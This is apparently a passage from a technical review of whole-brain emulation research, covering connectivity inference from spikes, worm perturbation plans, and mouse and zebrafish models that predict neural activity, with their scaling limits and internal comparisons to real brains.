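The example with A, B and C leaves out timing, which real recordings include. If A drives B, B should respond a few milliseconds after A. That order alone doesn't show that A drives B, because C's signal might reach A before it reaches B, but the exact shape of the delay gives more information.

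Wakhloo and Mizera (2026), in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, use this to recover connections from spikes alone. Every synapse smooths the signal that passes through it, so the fastest fluctuations fade most. A direct connection smooths the signal once. A shared input from C goes through two synapses, one onto A and one onto B, and loses more of its fast part. In a standard model, the direct effect shrinks about 32-fold when the frequency rises tenfold, while the shared effect shrinks about 1,000-fold. At high frequencies, almost all that remains is

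Cᵢⱼ ≈ VᵢⱼCⱼⱼ + CᵢᵢVⱼᵢ*

Here Cᵢⱼ measures how neurons i and j fluctuate together, Cᵢᵢ and Cⱼⱼ measure how each fluctuates alone, and Vᵢⱼ is the effective connection from j to i. The asterisk marks a complex conjugate, which reverses time. Since an effect can't come before its cause, the method can distinguish the connection from j to i from the one from i to j.

Wakhloo and Mizera tested this on a simulated network of 1,000 integrate-and-fire neurons, each with about 100 inputs. They recovered the effective connections among 200 of the neurons from 5.6 hours of those neurons' spikes, without using the simulation's equations. This is good evidence that passive recordings can sometimes reveal causal connections, even when most of the network is unrecorded.

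The method works only if the network is in a steady state in which neurons fire mostly out of step and synapses don't change. The test used fluctuations of up to 500 cycles per second. Calcium imaging at 30 images per second can't capture anything above 15 cycles per second, and fMRI is far slower, so in practice the method needs electrodes, which reach relatively few cells. It recovers the strength of a connection multiplied by the receiving neuron's sensitivity, not the strength of the synapse alone.

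*Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons* (2015) had also succeeded in simulation, recovering a chain of neuron groups hidden in a random network from thousands of simulated spike trains. Real brains are harder, partly because nobody knows the correct model to fit. In 2020, Abhranil Das and Ila Fiete showed that this can cause errors even when an experimenter records every neuron. According to Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020), fitting tends to find connections that don't exist if the model differs from the true dynamics and the neurons are strongly interconnected. Collecting more data doesn't remove this bias.

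Brains may well be in the range where this happens. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* fits a network model to brain recordings and finds that only strong interconnection, at 0.82 on the study's scale, reproduces all three statistics. A network at 0.1 could match two of them if its outside input were about three times as strong, but it could not match the third. A well-chosen measurement can therefore sometimes distinguish between networks that other measurements cannot.

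Detailed behavior can also narrow down which mechanisms could have produced it, because two mechanisms that both get the right answer may make different mistakes. In *Setting up for failure*, Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025) trained recurrent networks to reproduce the full pattern of people's or animals' responses in a task, including the mistakes. They had too little behavioral data for this, so they first fitted a statistical model to the data and used it to generate more. The networks' internal dynamics then matched some qualitative features that others had reported in macaque brains, but this is far from enough to identify one mechanism.

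### How many perturbations it would take

Experimenters can distinguish the two models in the example by setting A to 2 in ten trials. If model 2 is true, the average of B will have a standard error of about 0.3, so an average near 1.6 would almost rule out model 2. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) includes interventions in its definition of reverse engineering a circuit. It treats copying a system's inputs and outputs, which cochlear implants try to do for the ear, as perhaps the simplest version of the task.

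*The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Baker and colleagues, 2023) proposes starting with *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. The paper says it is "essentially impossible" to estimate neurons' effects on each other from behavior or ongoing activity, because many combinations of neuronal properties can produce the same behavior. It therefore proposes stimulating neurons and recording how all the others respond.

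In Haspel and colleagues' plan, each neuron has a 1-in-150 chance of producing a protein that lets light switch it on, so most worms have one to three controllable neurons. A machine places ten paralyzed worms side by side under a microscope, flashes the light and records calcium throughout their nervous systems. One setup could process about 50,000 worms a year. They think this is enough to measure the effects of stimulating neurons in pairs, and they count about 90,000 pairs.

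They estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, that fitting the model would take 900,000 seconds of recording, such as 1,000 seconds from each of 900 worms. That is 250 hours, although the paper mistakenly gives it as 250 days. In a simulation of 100 neurons with simple linear dynamics, longer recordings improved predictions somewhat, and artificial perturbations improved them much more.

Some of the tools exist. Zanichelli and colleagues describe TWISP, a worm strain with both light-activated proteins and calcium indicators in all its neurons. But The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* notes that existing worm datasets are too small for a whole-worm model and that the wiring, molecular and activity data come from different worms.

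The same approach becomes impractical in larger brains. Stimulating each of a mouse's 70 million neurons once, at one per second, would take more than two years, and stimulating every pair would take about 78 million years. A single human cortical neuron has about 10,000 inputs, which form 50 million pairs, and Haspel and colleagues say that identifying such a neuron's response by stimulation seems infeasible. They hope instead that studying the worm will show researchers how to predict neurons' effects from connectomes with molecular labels. That would require the structural scan that training on activity is meant to avoid.

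These totals assume that every pair of neurons needs its own experiment, which is probably too pessimistic, because most pairs have no direct connection and neurons of the same type may behave alike. Das and Fiete also found that a simple input that suppresses activity across a network could reduce the bias in inferred connections, if researchers record the network as it recovers. Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020) describes this input as low-dimensional, so it would not require controlling each neuron separately.

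Another option in Emulator theory is to model parcels. With 128 parcels there are only 8,128 pairs, and an experimenter stimulating one pair per second could cover them all in under two and a half hours. However, a parcel may contain thousands of neurons, and many ways of stimulating it look the same in the recording but affect the rest of the brain differently. The experiment would measure the effects of only one kind of stimulation, so the model's predictions about the others would be guesses.

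### Unrecorded regions and slow chemical changes

In practice, C is usually most of the brain. *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* fits a network model to activity from the motor cortex, which helps control movement. A wide range of models had almost the same error. At one extreme, the neurons had no connections with each other and input from elsewhere produced the whole pattern of activity. At the other, strong connections inside the motor cortex produced much of it. A researcher using these two models to predict what would happen if the outside input stopped would get very different answers.

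Unrecorded activity can also distort a model's estimates of the connections between neurons. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* finds that these estimates are biased when the unrecorded activity fluctuates slowly enough to be correlated from one moment to the next. The bias is larger when the neurons are strongly coupled, and a method that favors models with few connections reduces it.

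*Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) considers a researcher who knows the true equations and the true weights of every recorded neuron. If the researcher records only a tiny fraction of the neurons, the reconstructed dynamics can still be far from the real ones.

A model can make up for some of this by using a longer history. If C affects A now and B a moment later, A's recent activity contains information about C. Mitelut's equation uses only the previous state, but a builder could give R the last ten seconds or the last hour. This works only for hidden causes that leave a trace in the recorded activity before the moment being predicted.

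Slow chemical changes often don't. Suppose a neuromodulator sets how strongly a neuron responds:

response = g × input

If g stays at 1 throughout an afternoon's recording, a network will learn that the response equals the input and leave out g. When the animal is hungry or frightened and g rises to 2, the network's prediction will be half the true value. Recording in many states would help, particularly if the researchers could also measure the chemical. Haspel and colleagues want their worm model to cover neuromodulators, direct electrical contacts between cells, support cells called glia, and the effect of the body's shape on its neurons.

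### Learning rules and long-term memory

Learning is even harder to infer, because its effects may be too small to see in the time available. Suppose a synapse strengthens by 0.01% an hour. During an hour-long recording, no experiment could distinguish it from a synapse that never changes. After a year at the same rate, it would be 2.4 times as strong. Two models could therefore agree almost perfectly on a recording but behave very differently later. Haspel and colleagues leave learning out of their first worm model because they rely on recordings that last minutes.

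Long recordings like the ones Mitelut proposes would include a lot of learning, but an animal learns any particular thing for the first time only once. If electrodes take a million samples while a rodent discovers where the food is, the recording still contains only one example of that discovery. Many different rules for changing synapses could also produce the same improvement in behavior and the same shift in a parcel's average activity. To tell these rules apart, researchers would probably need to watch individual synapses, or train many animals under carefully varied conditions.

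Memory is a problem for the state-update equation itself. A mouse that learns to fear a tone could sit quietly before and after training with the same recorded activity w and the same sensory input s. When the tone then plays, the untrained mouse keeps sitting and the trained one freezes. The memory is stored in the synapses, which w doesn't include, so R would have to produce different outputs from identical inputs, which no function can do.

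One solution is to give R an input history long enough to include the training session. Language models similarly use information from earlier in a conversation without changing their weights. For Mitelut's rodents, though, two years of history would be 8 trillion samples per animal. A more practical solution is to give R internal variables that change slowly and can store what happened. Training would still have to discover how those variables should change, which amounts to discovering the learning rule.

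Even a correct learning rule wouldn't supply memories that formed before the recording started. A childhood address that someone never thinks of in the scanner may leave no detectable trace in the data. Stanford's Digital Brain Project plans to record roughly 140 hours per person, which is less than 0.1% of the time a thirty-year-old has spent awake. Researchers could ask participants about their past, and each answer would help the model reproduce that memory and perhaps a few related ones. For other memories, a model trained on many people could only guess what someone similar would be likely to remember.

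## Models that predict neural activity in animals

Networks trained on recordings from mice, zebrafish and worms can predict held-out activity much better than simple guesses. But the recordings cover either about 0.01% of a mouse's brain or most of the brain of a six-day-old fish, and the longest standard forecasts are half a minute long. Few of these models have run with their own predictions as input, which an emulation would have to do all the time.

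### A model of mouse visual cortex

The clearest success so far is in mouse visual cortex. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained their network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from around 66,000 neurons (Zanichelli and colleagues give 67,000). The neurons came from eight mice, so each mouse contributed on average about two hours of recordings from about 8,000 neurons, or 0.01% of the 70 million in its brain.

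All of these were excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to spike, and they lay within about 0.4 millimeters of the brain's surface. The mice had their heads fixed under a microscope that took six or seven images per second. They could walk on a treadmill while natural videos played on a screen.

The model has four parts. The perspective module works out what reached the retina by converting the pupil's position into a rotation of the eye, then tracing straight lines from points on the retina to the screen. The modulation module condenses the mouse's running speed, pupil size and change in pupil size into eight numbers that reflect how alert it is. Both modules feed the core, which contains most of the model's capacity. Half of the core detects patterns in space and time, and the other half has a memory that carries information from one video frame to the next.

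The core outputs 512 features at each location in the picture. The readout then gives every neuron n one location, 512 weights wₙ and a constant bₙ:

predicted response of neuron n = exp(wₙ · h + bₙ)

Here h stands for the 512 features at that neuron's location. Everything the model learns about a single neuron is in these few hundred numbers, and all neurons share the core.

Removing the perspective module lowered accuracy by only 2.3%, and removing the modulation module lowered it by 2.8%, so most of the accuracy probably comes from the video. The model never receives any neuron's earlier activity, so it doesn't predict the next brain state from the last one, whereas Mitelut's network R would. It also doesn't run on its own output, because the experimenter has to supply the video and the mouse's real movements throughout.

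### Scoring predictions of a noisy neuron

A neuron responds differently each time a mouse watches the same video, so even a perfect model of the video's effects could not match every response. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test videos, averaged each neuron's responses, and calculated a normalized correlation:

normalized correlation = raw correlation / highest possible correlation

The raw correlation compares the model's average prediction with the neuron's average response. The highest possible correlation is an estimate of what a perfect model could reach, given how noisy the neuron is:

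highest possible correlation = √[(N × V − v) / ((N − 1) × V)]

N is the number of repeats, V is the variance over time of the averaged response, and v is the average variance of a single response.

Suppose the video causes fluctuations with a variance of 1, and everything else adds a variance of 9 on each viewing. Then v is 10. Averaging ten viewings reduces the 9 to 0.9, so V is 1.9 and the highest possible correlation is 0.73. A model with a raw correlation of 0.50 would have a normalized correlation of 0.69. But its correlation with the neuron on any single viewing would be only about 0.22, because the video causes only a tenth of the neuron's variance.

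Normalized correlation is a sensible score for studying vision, but a model could score perfectly on it and still miss a lot that an emulation would need. The other nine-tenths may include random noise, but also whatever the mouse was expecting, remembering or about to do.

### New mice and new stimuli

Wang and colleagues tested whether the core had learned something common to all mice by freezing it and fitting only the other three parts to four new mice, using between 4 and 76 minutes of video. They also trained complete models from scratch on the same data. The models with the shared core needed less than 30 minutes of recording to bring every mouse's median normalized correlation above 0.65, while the models trained from scratch needed more than 60. A correlation of 0.65 corresponds to about 42% of the variance that the stimulus could explain.

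The tests also included stimuli very unlike the training videos: still photographs, small drifting stripe patterns, flashing dots, moving noise and fields of moving dots. After training on a new mouse's responses to 16 minutes of ordinary video, the models with the shared core scored above 0.55 on the drifting stripes. Models trained from scratch needed more than an hour of video to do as well.

In another test, the researchers measured each neuron's preferred stimulus angle in three mice and in their models. For the 11% of neurons with the sharpest preferences, the median difference between mouse and model was 4 degrees. It rose to 7 degrees when the comparison was widened to 43% of neurons by including those with weaker preferences.

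These are good results, because a model that has only memorized its training data often fails under distribution shift. The core seems to have learned something general about how mouse visual cortex responds to images. The shift was limited, though, since every test still involved a head-fixed mouse watching a screen without doing a task. Wang and colleagues describe the model as covering only parts of the visual system during passive viewing. They also compared the fitted weights with the neurons' anatomy, which is relevant to how the model works internally but not to how well it predicts activity.

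### OmniMouse

Many of the same researchers later tested how far the approach would scale. In *OmniMouse*, Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) combined 323 recording sessions from the visual cortex of 73 mice, with over 2.3 million neurons in total. They used a similar setup, with calcium imaging at 6 to 14 images per second and the mouse's head fixed above a running wheel. An average session includes about 7,000 neurons, so each recording still covers only about 0.01% of a mouse's brain.

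The dataset contains more than 150 billion tokens, not counting samples created by interpolation. Each token is one measurement of one neuron. The total is large because the dataset covers so many neurons. Each neuron has only about 65,000 measurements on average, or 1.3 to 3 hours of recording.

During training, the network receives a short stretch of data with parts hidden and learns to predict the hidden parts. The researchers hid data in 119 different patterns so that one network could learn several tasks. In the neural tasks, it always predicts the last second of activity in 3,072 randomly chosen neurons. Depending on the task, it can use the preceding second of activity, simultaneous activity from other neurons, the video, or a combination of these. In the behavioral task, it predicts the mouse's running speed, pupil size and gaze from neural activity.

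The table shows how well four versions did. The scores are single-trial correlations, not corrected for noise. Model sizes are in millions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

| Task | 5 million, 8 sessions | 5 million, 323 sessions | 80 million, 323 sessions | 300 million, 323 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast one second from past activity | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
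| Forecast with the video as well | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Predict neurons from 256 others | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Predict from 256 others and the video | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Decode behavior (average) | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Training on forty times as many sessions improved every score. Making the model sixteen times larger also improved every score, but by less. Each doubling of data or model size raised the forecasting score by about the same amount, less than 0.01. Increasing model size stopped helping at around 80 million parameters, while adding data continued to help. Willeke and colleagues conclude that data is now the bottleneck. By contrast, text for training language models has mostly been plentiful enough for larger models to keep improving.

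Architecture also affects performance. When the researchers trained an earlier forecasting model on the same eight sessions, it scored 0.12, compared with 0.18 for OmniMouse. When trained on all its data, OmniMouse also beat the winner of a 2023 competition to predict activity in mouse visual cortex from video, scoring 0.33 to the winner's 0.29.

These scores are not comparable to the much higher 0.65 in Wang and colleagues' study, because the measures differ. In the worked example above, even a perfect model of the video's effects would have a single-trial correlation of only 0.32. Without a noise estimate for each task, readers can't tell how much a model that scores 0.25 could still improve.

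The seven mice in the test were also in every training set, so the scores measure how well the model predicts new moments in familiar mice. The model predicts the whole second at once from real data, without using its own output as input. Running speed and pupil size give little information about what each leg is doing, so decoding them may not be much of a step toward driving a virtual body. Willeke and colleagues also caution that the mice's behavior was spontaneous, so the method might not transfer to more complex behavior.

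### Forecasting a whole fish brain

Larval zebrafish are transparent, so a microscope can record most of the brain at once. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark for forecasting neural activity, based on such a recording. It covers 71,721 neurons in one six-day-old fish for about two hours, at slightly more than one image per second. The researchers paralyzed the fish, fixed it in place, and read its attempts to swim from the motor nerves in its tail. Those signals controlled moving patterns projected beneath the fish, so it could "swim" through a simple virtual world.

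Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the recording covers 70–80% of the fish's neurons. An electron microscope scan of the same brain shows about 190,000 cell bodies, but these include cells that aren't neurons, and the scan covers a larger volume. The recording missed some cells on the underside of the brain. It was also about a hundred times too slow to follow the fastest spiking in zebrafish, so the benchmark tests predictions of a smoothed version of the brain's activity.

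A model receives either 4 images (about 4 seconds) or 256 images (about 4 minutes) and has to predict the next 32, which is roughly half a minute. The score at each step is the mean absolute error:

error at step h = average of |predicted activity − recorded activity| over all neurons and starting times

Lueckmann and colleagues trained models on eight visual conditions, including flashes, rotating stripes and darkness, and tested them on later parts of the same conditions. They used a ninth condition only for testing.

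Forecasting one step ahead is fairly easy because the glow from calcium fades slowly, and a good forecast can come mostly from that slowness. Suppose each neuron's signal has a correlation of 0.9 with its value one image earlier, and the correlation is multiplied by 0.9 again with each further step. Simply repeating the latest value would then give a forecast that has a correlation of 0.9 with the real signal one step ahead, but only 0.03 at 32 steps.

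The benchmark compares trained models with two simple forecasts. One uses each neuron's recent average activity. The other uses the neuron's average response to what the fish will be seeing on the screen, which has to be known in advance. Most of the trained models did better than both overall. But when models were given a short stretch of past activity, only 53 of 120 runs beat the stimulus-based forecast at the 32nd step, half a minute ahead.

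In *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video*, Immer, Lueckmann and colleagues (2025) gave their network the three-dimensional video itself instead of one signal per neuron. This produced the best predictions among models given short contexts. The network's average correlation with real activity over the half minute was 0.15 with 4 images of context and 0.19 with 256, compared with 0.12 and 0.16 for the best of the other models. A correlation of 0.19 corresponds to less than 4% of the variance. Some of the rest must be unpredictable noise, but the experiment had too few repeats to estimate how much.

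AI systems have since written forecasting programs for the benchmark. Bicker (2026), in *Aster*, reports that one such program matched the video model's one-step error of 0.0182 with 190 times less computing power. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a Google system that wrote a program with an error of 0.0176, about 3% lower. The best models forecast half a minute ahead, but they are accurate mostly in the first few seconds.

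### Predicting each neuron from its own past

The benchmark also showed that models could forecast a neuron's activity about as well without data from other neurons. The video model was an exception when it had only 4 images of context. To find out why, Immer and colleagues randomly swapped signals between neurons, leaving the cells in place. The average error rose from 0.0267 to 0.0272, which suggests that the model used relationships between neighboring cells, though these improved its forecasts only slightly. With longer contexts, data from the rest of the brain brought little further benefit.

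Duan, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *POCO*, found a similar pattern in zebrafish, mice and worms. Their model combines a forecast from each neuron's own history with a summary of what the whole recorded population is doing. They score it against a forecast that repeats the last value:

prediction score = 1 − (model's squared error / squared error from repeating the last value)

A score of 0.4 therefore means 40% less squared error. In mice, the full model scored 0.420, and a version that used only each neuron's own past scored 0.409. For individual neurons in zebrafish, the full model scored 0.429 in one dataset, compared with 0.417 for the version without the summary, and 0.251 in the other, compared with 0.254. The summary helped more when the researchers first reduced the fish's activity to 512 combined signals, raising the score from 0.417 to 0.525 in one dataset. In one of the two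 worm datasets, the summary made the forecasts worse.

POCO predicts 16 images ahead, which is about 15 seconds in the slowest fish recordings but only 3 seconds in the mouse recordings.

Neurons could still affect each other substantially despite these results, since a neuron's own past already reflects earlier input from its neighbors and slow imaging hides fast interactions. But a model can forecast well while learning very little about how one neuron affects another.

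### Running a model on its own output

Mitelut's emulator would use each prediction as the input for the next, but most of the models above avoid this. Immer and colleagues' network, for example, takes the number of steps ahead as an input and predicts each future image directly from real data. They found that this worked better than feeding predictions back in. This approach works well on forecasting benchmarks, but an emulation would soon run out of real data to predict from.

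Fatehmanesh Vegas, Gornet and colleagues (2025), in *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior*, ran their model forward. They trained it on public whole-brain recordings of zebrafish, using calcium signals that another program had converted into each neuron's probability of spiking. One type of layer combines information from different neurons at the same moment, and another combines information from each neuron's past. Comparing every pair among up to about 100,000 neurons would take too much computing power, so the model sorts neurons into clusters of a few hundred and compares them only within clusters, which makes it a sparse-attention model.

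The researchers tested the model on a fish that had not contributed to the training data. The model received 4 seconds of activity, in 12 steps, along with the stimulus. Its average error when predicting one step ahead was below 0.02, on a scale where a neuron's spike probability runs from 0 to 1. This error is hard to judge on its own, because if a typical neuron had a spike probability of 0.01, always predicting zero would give an average error of 0.01.

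To run the model forward, the researchers added each prediction to the 4-second window and dropped the oldest step. After 12 predictions, the window contained no real neural activity, although the model still received the real stimulus. The error grew more slowly than the number of steps. The predicted activity neither died out nor exploded, although many free-running models fail in one of those two ways.

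The model's error would level off even if the model drifted into activity that was typical of a fish but wrong for that moment, because errors between two realistic patterns of brain activity can only get so large. The plateau therefore doesn't show that the model stayed close to that particular fish's brain activity. The researchers did show that predicted and real brain states had similar overall distributions, but they made that comparison using one-step predictions. A stronger test would check whether, after a minute or an hour, the free-running model still predicted the fish's activity better than an average response did.

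A second network predicted the fish's behavior from four successive brain states, with an average correlation of 0.42. The researchers also used this network to search, only in simulation, for patterns of stimulation that might evoke new behavior. Together, the two networks come closer than the others to Mitelut's R and E, though they don't control a body that could change what the fish senses next.

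The table compares the main models. The shares of the brain are for one animal, and the recording lengths for OmniMouse and POCO are calculated from the number of samples.

| Model | Neurons recorded | Length of recording | Freedom to move | Run on its own output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse visual cortex (Wang and colleagues) | About 8,000 per mouse (0.01%) | About 2 hours per mouse | Head fixed, on a treadmill | No, needs real video and behavior |
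| OmniMouse (Willeke and colleagues) | About 7,000 per session (0.01%) | 1.3–3 hours per session | Head fixed, on a wheel | No, predicts one second from real data |
| Zebrafish video model (Immer and colleagues) | 71,721 (70–80%) | About 2 hours | Paralyzed and fixed in place | No, predicts 32 steps from real data |
| Zebrafish sparse-attention model (Fatehmanesh Vegas and colleagues) | Most of the brain | Not stated | Fixed under a microscope | Yes, with real stimuli |
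| POCO (Duan and colleagues) | 1,600 in mice (0.002%), 11,000–77,000 in zebrafish, about 130 in worms (over 40%) | 16–65 minutes | Varies by dataset | No, predicts 16 steps from real data |

### What more data adds

More data usually improves these models, but each addition helps less. *iBrain* (2026) describes a model trained on equal amounts of spike recordings and electrical recordings from inside the skull. Increasing the total from 500 to 7,160 hours raised the share of variance explained from 88.2% to 91.4% on one benchmark and from 88.7% to 90.3% on another. On the first benchmark, each doubling of the data reduced the unexplained variance by about 8% on average. At that rate, halving the remaining unexplained variance would take more than 300 times as much data, or over two million hours. That estimate is probably too low, since the gains were already shrinking beyond 2,000 hours.

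*iBrain* suggests that this is because recordings from the same subject and session are highly redundant. This redundancy also makes token counts misleading, and it means that data from new subjects and tasks may be more useful than extra hours from the old ones.

Adding animals makes training harder, because the model has to learn what they have in common despite their differences. *BrainWideBench* (2026) identifies variation between animals and sessions as a central obstacle to scaling. In Immer and colleagues' experiments, training first on two or eight other zebrafish made forecasts for the benchmark fish very slightly worse, while about 14% more data from the same fish reduced the error by 1.5%. Lueckmann and colleagues expect models trained on their fish to lose accuracy on others.

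Pooling data across animals worked for Wang and colleagues' mice. One possible reason is that their core takes video as input, which has the same format for every mouse, whereas the fish model had to transfer what it had learned about neural activity itself. Duan and colleagues also improved their forecasts by training on several animals at once, but the gain was larger in one zebrafish dataset, where the score rose from 0.466 to 0.525, than in mice, where it rose from 0.415 to 0.420.

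Coarser recordings may be easier to combine across animals. *Cross-Subject Modeling for Widefield Calcium Imaging via Atlas-Aligned Spatiotemporal Tokenization* (2026) divides images of the brain's surface into patches and matches them to a standard map, so each patch, unlike a single neuron, has a counterpart in every animal. The model's predictions of behavior kept improving as the training data grew from 5% of the dataset to all of it. The drawback is that each patch blends the activity of many neurons.

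Willeke and colleagues suggest that much larger datasets might suddenly give models new abilities, as they argue happened with language models. Their own curves show only smooth improvement so far, and the improvement in predicting neural activity is fairly small.

### Why the curves don't extend to a whole brain

A scaling curve shows how a model's accuracy changes as researchers add more of the same kind of data and repeat the same test. OmniMouse's curves show that more recordings of visual cortex improve predictions of activity there. They don't show how accuracy would change if the model also had to predict activity in the brain regions that control hunger, fear or movement.

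Visual cortex is probably one of the easier regions to start with, because experimenters can control much of its input with a screen. OmniMouse's forecasts improved from 0.25 to 0.34 when it received the video. For many deeper regions, the most important input comes from the rest of the brain, and nobody can supply that to a model the way they can supply a video. In the zebrafish benchmark, errors tended to be larger in the pallium, which probably contributes to learning and memory. This could be partly because the benchmark's error measure gives larger values for more active regions.

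The curves also measure predictions over seconds at most. A small improvement in a one-second forecast might greatly extend how long a free-running model stays accurate, or it might make almost no difference. Finding out would require a separate curve plotting how long the free-running model stays accurate.

Model size is a much smaller obstacle to modeling a whole mouse brain than getting the recordings. OmniMouse stores 128 numbers to identify each neuron, so the whole brain would need about 9 billion, fewer than the number of parameters in many language models. At 7,000 neurons per session, recording every neuron once would take 10,000 sessions, even if the microscope could reach all of them. Each neuron would be recorded with only about one in 10,000 of the others, so the data would contain almost no direct evidence of how most of the brain's neurons act together.

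## Tests of whether accurate models work like the brain

Two models can predict the same recordings equally well but compute their predictions differently. To test whether a model works like a brain, researchers can examine its internal activity, compare the model with anatomical data not used in its training, or perturb both the model and the animal and compare their responses. These tests suggest that the best models have captured some of the brain's structure, but that a model's prediction score is a poor guide to how much.

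### Inside the mouse model

In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) showed Wang and colleagues' model of mouse visual cortex 88 short clips of drifting stripes, lines and dots. They sampled 2,000 units at each of several stages of the model and compared the units' responses with earlier recordings from the retina and primary visual cortex (V1) of mice. They call the ten-layer, pattern-detecting half of the model's core the encoder, and the half with a memory the recurrent stage.

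The first test measured how easily someone could tell from the activity which kind of clip was playing. In mice, this was easy in both the retina and V1. In the model, responses to different kinds of clip were mixed together in the first layer and separated most clearly at the recurrent stage.

Next, they grouped units that responded alike. Real retinal cells form distinct groups that match known cell types, while V1 neurons vary smoothly from one kind of response to another. The encoder contained units that responded strongly to everything, which have no counterpart in the retina. In the readout, units formed sharply separate groups whose members all responded in the same way. Combining these groups gave final outputs that varied smoothly, as in V1, but too many of them responded briefly and then went quiet.

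They also traced how activity developed during a clip. In mice, it follows a different path for each stimulus. In the eighth of the encoder's ten layers, activity simply grew stronger for every stimulus. Separate paths like those in mice appeared only from the recurrent stage onward, and they crossed less often than in mice. Real brains may have more complex dynamics, although noise in the recordings could explain some of the difference.

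Averaged over four standard measures of similarity, the recurrent stage scored 0.53 against V1. The final output scored 0.48, even though its units are supposed to represent neurons in the visual cortex. The encoder scored 0.26 to 0.33 against the retina, lower than the recurrent stage's 0.40.

Bertram and colleagues therefore call the model only a "partial digital twin", because it predicts neural responses to video reasonably well but computes them differently from the mouse brain. The mismatch with the retina isn't very surprising, since nobody trained the encoder to resemble one. The brief responses at the output are more of a problem, although the comparison recordings came from other mice in a different experiment. These differences don't matter if the model is only used for prediction, but Bertram and colleagues argue that a digital twin must be similar enough internally to support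 conclusions about mechanisms and interventions. They suggest adding memory to the early layers and limiting the readout to fewer, more mixed features.

### Eight models with similar scores

*Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (Lima, Beyeler and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models of mouse V1 that were trained on the same recordings from three mice running freely in an arena. The models differed only in the part that processes each video frame. The researchers froze the trained models and examined them at three levels.

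The first tests measured what information a simple weighted sum of a model's internal values could recover. Accuracy at identifying a striped pattern's angle from eight possibilities ranged from 41% to 78%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. All the models detected a flashed target more reliably as its contrast rose, but most did little better than chance at judging which way a field of dots was moving.

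In most models, individual units were moderately selective for particular angles and responded best to coarse patterns, roughly as V1 neurons do. Lima and colleagues caution that this similarity doesn't make any one unit equivalent to a neuron.

The third level was the activity of the whole population. Its variation can be split into components, each a pattern of activity across many units, and ranked from largest to smallest. The researchers fitted the formula

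variance of component k ∝ k^(−α)

In mouse V1, α is close to 1, so the 200th component has about a tenth of the variance of the 20th. If α were 2, it would have a hundredth. The models generally had a higher α than V1, so a few patterns accounted for more of their activity.

Models that predicted neurons better also tended to be more like V1 internally. Across the eight models, prediction accuracy correlated with performance on angles (0.79), performance on contrast (0.88) and α (−0.81). This supports the hope that improving a model's predictions makes it work more like the brain, though eight closely related models are a small sample.

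But models with similar prediction scores could still differ greatly. Two of the models scored 0.527 and 0.533 and did almost equally well on contrast, yet one identified angles with 78% accuracy and the other with 61%. At most one of them can represent angles the way a mouse does. Lima and colleagues also cite earlier work in which pushing a model's predicted responses toward the population structure of V1 made its predictions less accurate. Training for accuracy alone can therefore make a model either more or less realistic.

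### What activity reveals about anatomy

Some of the best evidence that these models capture real structure is that they can predict facts about the brain that weren't in their training data. Stanford Medicine (2025) reports that the digital twin of one mouse, trained only on neural activity, predicted the anatomical locations and types of the mouse's neurons. Wang and colleagues also used the model to predict the shapes of neurons' branches and which neurons connect. They could check these predictions against a detailed anatomical map of the same neurons.

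A model that had only memorized responses would be unlikely to do this. However, neurons of different types often respond to different things, so an accurate description of what a neuron responds to should contain clues to its type, however the network computes the response. Serre and Pavlick call the match with anatomy partial and say it does not reveal the circuit mechanisms by which cortex computes.

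A much simpler model has found similar structure in larval zebrafish. *Spontaneous Brain Activity Emerges from Pairwise Interactions in the Larval Zebrafish Brain* uses a pairwise maximum entropy model, which makes as few assumptions as possible beyond the average activity of each population of neurons and how often each pair is active together. In its standard form, the probability of a brain state s is

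P(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the activity of population i, hᵢ is its tendency to be active, and Jᵢⱼ is the strength of its interaction with population j. The fitted interactions corresponded strongly to known anatomical connections. This is a success for inferring structure from activity, but Jᵢⱼ is the same in both directions, so it can't show which population drives the other.

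### A simulated fish with known wiring

The connections inside a model are hard to check when nobody knows the true ones. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) avoided this problem in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* by recording from a simulated zebrafish. It has a body that swims in simulated water, two cameras for eyes, and a circuit that turns moving patterns into swimming. They recorded 36 units of this circuit 1,000 times a second, for just under seven minutes in total, while the fish saw four kinds of motion. An AI system then wrote and refined hundreds of programs to predict the activity, using data from three of the four kinds of motion.

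The best program ran for 256 steps on its own predictions and the true sensory input. Its average error on held-out recordings was almost ten times lower than that of standard forecasting models. Its accuracy fell sharply on the fourth kind of motion.

To find out what connections the program had learned, the researchers calculated how much a tiny change in one unit would alter each of the others a step later:

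effective connection from j to i = ∂aᵢ(t) / ∂aⱼ(t − 1)

where aᵢ is the activity of unit i. In the simulated fish, one group of 24 units gets its input from eight units at an earlier stage, and the 24 have no connections with each other. The program largely missed the real input and had strong connections within the group instead. It was predicting these units mainly from their own recent activity, which worked only as long as the visual motion was familiar.

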